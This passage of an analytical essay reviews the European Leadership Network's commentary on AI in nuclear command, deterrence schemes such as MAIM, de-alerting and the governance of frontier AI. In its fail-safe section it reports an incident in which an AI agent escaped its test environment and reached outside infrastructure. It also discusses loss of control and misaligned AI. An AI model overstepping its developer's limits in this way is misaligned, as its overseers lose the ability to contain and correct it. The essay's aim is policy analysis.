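ELN authors who discuss nuclear systems in detail say little about superintelligence, and those who mention rogue or misaligned AI as an existential threat do not explain how that threat would arise. Keeping a human in the loop and allowing more time for decisions are sensible protections against a false warning, but they would do very little against an AI system whose actions did not involve a launch order.

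### Is the fear of takeover a distraction?

Duforest gives no argument for his first claim, that fears of a takeover are probably unfounded. He also describes the feared system as "sentient", but the argument above does not require sentience. A program can pursue a goal without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it plays to win.

The claim about distraction is stronger. Ministers and officials have limited time, and a warning about a future superintelligence might make a flawed targeting tool seem harmless by comparison. Kinninmont and colleagues note that talk of huge risks can overwhelm audiences. The remedies also differ, since slowing frontier AI development would not repair an old warning computer, and banning AI from nuclear command would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

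However, the two concerns share some causes. Duforest himself lists misalignment and opacity among the reasons to keep AI away from nuclear command, and research that helped people understand models would be useful for both problems. NEVER's record also suggests that one concern need not distract from the other, since its podcast episode on existential risk from AI let Saltini discuss the ordinary failures of language models with a new audience. NEVER is only one small project, but Duforest gives no example of such distraction. The two concerns are likely to conflict most over money and officials' time, where a government may have to choose between them.

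### Should nuclear experts help to govern AI?

Jones, who ran the ELN's network and communications, argued in April 2025 that nuclear experts should help govern AI in general, including its civilian uses, because they know how to manage escalation and build rules between rivals. Like nuclear technology, AI has peaceful and military uses, and it could shorten decision time and start a new arms race.

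He compares controls on AI exports with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that sets guidelines for trade in nuclear goods. The comparison works best for advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. It works badly for a finished AI model, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

Jones finds the voluntary safety policies of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promising. The policies aim to prevent the companies' models from contributing to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disasters. He suggests that nuclear experts could help improve them and invite company staff to workshops and unofficial talks between countries. Donaldson sees a danger in much the same voluntary system. Their views are largely compatible, since Jones also says that current efforts lack accountability and verification. Better advice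 would improve a company's policy, but the company could still drop the policy when a competitor got ahead.

He concedes three objections to copying nuclear governance, namely that states do not control AI, that there are no reliable tools for verifying what developers do, and that AI is harder to contain. He answers that the difficulty is "a reason to lead". That is a reason for someone to work on the problem, but not a reason to think nuclear experts would be good at it. Their most successful methods relied on things that AI lacks, such as scarce materials and large facilities that inspectors can visit. Their experience of negotiating with an enemy seems more transferable.

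Jones also says that efforts to govern nuclear weapons have prevented their further use. This may be true, but it is difficult to show because luck and deterrence may also have contributed. Payne points out that the world has had only about 80 years with nuclear weapons, and that the crises we can study are the ones that ended without nuclear use.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some AI strategists have borrowed from nuclear deterrence in a way that should worry people at the ELN. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

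Under this reasoning, a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, because the state's survival is at risk whether the rival loses control of the system or keeps control and gains overwhelming power. If both sides understand this, neither should try to race ahead.

The analogy has a serious flaw. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that could survive an attack and strike back was usually safer if it waited, but under MAIM waiting is dangerous because it may be too late to act once a rival succeeds. That rewards early attacks, which strategic stability is supposed to prevent. Each side would also need to know how close the other was to a breakthrough, and Jones has already conceded that there is no reliable way to check.

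*Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that deterrence of this kind could prevent an AI race, at least for a while, but warns that it could also cause military escalation. If companies protected their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could then start the kind of war that the ELN was founded to help prevent.

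Jones calls the MAIM analogy "provocative" and takes it as further evidence that AI needs international governance. He does not ask whether the threat would work or how a nuclear-armed state would respond to sabotage, although nuclear experts are unusually well placed to answer both questions.

### How soon might human-level AI arrive?

To show that the matter was urgent, Jones wrote that most machine-learning experts thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive by 2060. That forecast allows for a much earlier arrival.

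Timing matters a great deal for his proposal. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima. At that pace, talks that began in 2025 would produce a treaty on AI in 2048. If human-level AI arrived within a few years, governments would have to rely on steps that states and companies can take without a treaty.

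## 2026: decision time, fail-safe reviews and limits on AI agents

Most of the measures ELN authors proposed in 2026 would not need a treaty. They wanted governments to give leaders more time to decide in a crisis, keep checking their own safeguards and restrict what AI tools in military networks can access. Much of this is old nuclear diplomacy, but it is less clear how well it works when software prepares much of what a leader sees.

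### Why a human in the loop is not enough

The Firebreaks project is a collaboration between the ELN, the Arms Control Association, a membership organisation in Washington, and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research centre at the University of California. According to the ELN, the partners think analysts have explored the dangers of AI in nuclear operations at length, but their remedies have been "tentative and scattershot". Most of the effort has gone into defending the principle of keeping a human in the loop, which the US Congress restated in 2024 as a requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The partners consider this principle necessary but say it cannot prevent every kind of accident.

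Congress's wording has much the same gap as Britain's promise of political control, because a president who ordered a strike in response to a false report would still satisfy it.

Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes several ways such a report could reach a leader. He is a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to analyse drone footage with AI. When a military links several models together, a small error in one can grow as it passes through the others. Intelligence and conventional weapons systems outside NC3 also use AI, and leaders may not know it. An analyst might use a chatbot to frame a problem, and that framing could end up in a nuclear assessment with no record of its source. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

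He cites no case in which this has happened and admits that no simulation captures the whole command system in a crisis. Still, the mechanism is ordinary enough, since reports get summarised many times on their way up and sources drop out.

In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. That conclusion is now harder to support. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped to interpret large streams of data. The commander did not say which streams, so the statement does not prove that AI is part of nuclear warning.

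In the project's first stage, scholars of AI and of nuclear operations draft specific policy options. The partners then use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether these would suit the United States. Finally, they ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the proposals would work there, since a barrier designed around a president with sole authority may not fit India or Pakistan, where a committee decides. The ELN's main job is to find those experts through its European network.

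No menu or exercise results appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest thing to a preview is *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, in which Kimball (2026) makes his own proposals rather than reporting the project's findings. He proposes that states build automated "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices.

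### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer retreat, to discuss AI and nuclear war. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). The gathering was larger and broader than its predecessor in Chicago a year earlier, where about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts discussed nuclear war (Nobel Laureate Assembly, 2025).

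On 16 July, participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly issued the Rome Declaration, formally titled *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and say no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. They also ask nuclear-armed states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and carry out fail-safe reviews.

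The declaration also addresses AI unrelated to nuclear weapons. The participants call for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development. They say nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor and halt it. The declaration therefore covers both escalation between states and loss of control over AI, the two worries raised in the ELN's handbook.

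The word "reckless" weakens the treaty proposal because every government would describe its own use of AI as careful, and the declaration contains no test for distinguishing reckless from careful use.

Gryazin, an ELN fellow, responded on 27 July. He thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time, and that governments should meanwhile update existing tools. He also argues that nuclear weapons and AI need different instruments, because states can eventually eliminate warheads, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology already used in intelligence and military planning. This is a good argument against trying to abolish AI, but not against slowing the development of the most capable models, which he does not discuss.

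### More minutes for a decision

De-alerting, the most drastic of Gryazin's measures, means making weapons slower to launch, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles. An invented timetable shows what this would change. An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine close to its target might take 12. The timetable's other figures are assumptions for a state that wants to launch its missiles before the attack destroys them.

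| Step | Intercontinental missile | Nearby submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detecting and assessing the launch | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Left for the decision | 12 minutes | None: 6 minutes short |

Suppose AI halves the time for detection and assessment. The leader then has 16 minutes instead of 12 in the first case, and is still two minutes short in the second. The four extra minutes could help, but only if the leader spends them thinking. Military commanders often want AI to make decisions faster, which would use up the extra time.

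If the state has de-alerted its missiles and needs a day to make them ready, it cannot launch before the warheads land, so the leader does not have to decide before then. A false alarm will be clear within half an hour, because nothing explodes. If the attack is real, the leader decides how to respond with the weapons that survive.

The objection to de-alerting concerns the last condition. A state with most of its warheads in silos could lose them, so de-alerting is much safer for a country that has submarines at sea. It could also be dangerous in a crisis, because if one side started putting warheads back on missiles, the other might think it was preparing to attack and hurry to do the same. Gryazin does not address this problem. States could reduce it by making the return of warheads to missiles slow and visible, so that neither side gains much from starting first.

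The Rome participants also recommend an easier step, which is to give up launch on warning while leaving the missiles ready. This would free the leader from the 12-minute deadline, but a rival could not verify it, and a frightened leader could reverse it at once.

FAS (2025), an American research organisation, reported after a workshop of 30 specialists that nobody had tested the supposed benefits of AI for decision time against alternatives that might achieve them with less risk. De-alerting, which makes missiles slower to launch, seems an obvious alternative, and how it compares with AI deserves more study.

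### Hotlines, notifications and AI incidents

Other measures remove ambiguity. If a radar shows something strange, a hotline lets one leader ask the other what it is. Gryazin wants states to test their hotlines regularly, set them up where none exist, and agree on procedures for cyber disruption and AI-related incidents.

If an autonomous naval drone malfunctioned and entered waters near a rival's missile submarine base, its owner could use an incident channel to say that the drone was faulty and that operators were recalling it. An attacker might say the same thing, but the message becomes believable when the rival can check part of it, such as whether the drone turns round. The two sides would also need a secure way to prove who was speaking, since AI can imitate a leader's voice.

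A state that announces a missile test or a large exercise in advance lowers the chance that its rival will mistake the activity for an attack. In the false-alarm calculation for Saltini's 2023 framework, the announcement changes the starting probability, which a better detector cannot do. But the information has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket that it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews. They reported a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

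Announcements can also mislead. Russia described its build-up in Belarus in early 2022 as an exercise, and some of those troops then invaded Ukraine.

Gryazin bases his idea for AI on the Vienna Document, an agreement on conventional forces under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange military information, announce major activities and consult when tensions rise. An AI version could start with voluntary exchanges about each state's principles for human control, along with notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. He would keep sensitive nuclear systems out of the OSCE's discussions, which makes the idea easier for governments to accept but means the exchanges would reveal little about the most important software.

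### Giving the US–China statement some content

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, they did not define the term. Gryazin proposes three minimum conditions:

- Decision-makers must know when AI has generated an assessment.
- They must be able to challenge its assumptions and its level of confidence.
- They must keep both the authority and the time to disregard it.

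These are much more useful than the bare phrase, because an exercise could test each one. A team could give a leader a mix of human and AI assessments, some of them wrong, and see which ones the leader questioned.

They also compete with one another for time. In the timetable above, a leader with 12 minutes would have to learn which parts of a briefing came from AI, question them and then decide. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. Labels will also become less useful as AI spreads, because readers learn nothing from a label that appears on every document. Officials would have to do most of the questioning in peacetime, by finding out where a model tends to fail and agreeing how much weight to give its warnings.

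The problem of verification remains. Gryazin says that states should consider how to reassure one another, but does not say how they could.

### Fail-safe reviews and the escaped agent

A government can conduct a fail-safe review alone. Gryazin wants reviewers to ask whether safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use still work as states introduce AI. They would check whether anyone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether it remains clear who is responsible, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. He wants states to repeat the reviews, because a system that passed before a software update might fail after it.

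A review might, for instance, feed a realistic false attack into a copy of the warning system, as the training tape accidentally did to the real one in 1979. The reviewers could see whether officers caught it. They could then switch the AI off to see whether the officers could still do their jobs, since people lose skills they no longer practise.

A government conducting a fail-safe review assesses itself, as it does under the ELN's 2024 self-assessment framework, but even a secret review can lead it to fix a real fault. NTI's *Risky Business* points out that such measures do not always depend on consensus between states.

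Gryazin illustrates the need for such checks with an incident in which an OpenAI agent left its test environment and gained access to outside infrastructure. He says this does not demonstrate that a language model could get into a nuclear command system. He concludes that a developer's assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, and that several layers of barriers should stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their role.

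This is a sensible inference from one incident, and it fits Shanahan's observation that directing an advanced agent towards a task is easier than enforcing what it must not do. If engineers cannot rely on an agent to obey a prohibition, they have to make the forbidden action impossible, for example by giving the agent no connection to the network that carries launch orders.

Kimball's automated firebreaks would be harder to implement than access limits, which require a list of what each tool may access. To block actions that lead to nuclear escalation, software would have to recognise escalation. Stopping India's 2025 missile strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centres, for example, would have required information about what was nearby and a way to assess how Pakistan might interpret the attack.

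The incident is also closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than anything in the ELN's earlier work, because it involved a system getting past the limits its developer had set.

### The NPT conference drops human control

In January 2026, the ELN published the commentary *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026) ahead of that spring's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conference largely ignored emerging technologies.

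The first draft of the 2026 NPT Review Conference's outcome document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. Many states supported this, and several wanted stronger language on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. But the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that negotiators had removed the reference by the fourth revision. They kept a milder passage on discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, but it was not adopted either, because the conference ended on 22 May without agreement.

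Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the conference's failure mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. They also found that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. AI did not cause the failure, though InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the earlier wording on AI.

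Elbahtimy notes in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference* that France, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as Russia, opposed a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which passed anyway. Three of those four had already promised to keep humans in control. They seem to prefer making that promise themselves to having other countries write it for them.

This is awkward for Gryazin, who wants the P5 to develop a common agenda on human control, incidents and AI-generated warnings. The five can evidently cooperate, but in New York they did so to avoid commitments. His plan to start with national reviews and bilateral talks looks more realistic.

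Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press nuclear-armed states about AI. Lederer (2026) reported on 4 December, in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, that the 75 countries committed to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons had called for human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

### Who should restrain the developers?

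In the ELN's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (June 2026), programme lead Oliver Meier addresses the AI companies directly. He discusses *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, and the reply that Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah gave at the Vatican on 25 May. Meier complains that Olah said nothing about war and left it to people outside the companies to insist that they behave well. He concludes that governments must impose rules because the companies will not help.

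Meier's conclusion about regulation is stronger than his evidence about the companies, which comes mostly from one seven-minute speech. Olah's admission that commercial and political incentives sometimes conflict with doing the right thing is a rather good argument for the regulation Meier wants.

Gryazin gives developers a larger role. He says governments and international organisations should make and enforce the rules, while companies should provide transparency, access for testing, and systems that people can monitor and halt. In nuclear operations, he puts the main responsibility on states because they control the weapons and the doctrine.

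This division is reasonable for a tool in a command centre. For superintelligence, safety researchers do not know how to guarantee the requirement that people can halt the system. His list would also let a company build a model of any capability, as long as outsiders could test it.

Proposals from the AI field go further. In late July more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Clarke describes. They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Clarke calls the request vague, and it doesn't commit the signatories to anything, but it weakens Meier's claim that nobody in the private sector will help.

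In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar support. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would also outlaw superintelligent systems, but it has not become law.

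Gryazin and Amodei agree on outside testing but differ over timing and permission. Amodei would let a government stop a model before it is built. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid some models altogether.

No ELN publication found from August to early December 2026 addresses any of these three proposals. Gryazin's commentary appeared just before the July letter, so he could hardly have covered them. But he also did not discuss the Rome Declaration's own call for a slowdown, which was already available to him.

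That is a pity, because a slowdown between rivals raises questions that nuclear negotiators know well. If American companies waited 90 days between models, the US government would want to know whether Chinese companies were waiting too. Each government would need agreed signs of a violation, a way to ask about suspicious activity, and some idea of what to do if the answer was unconvincing.
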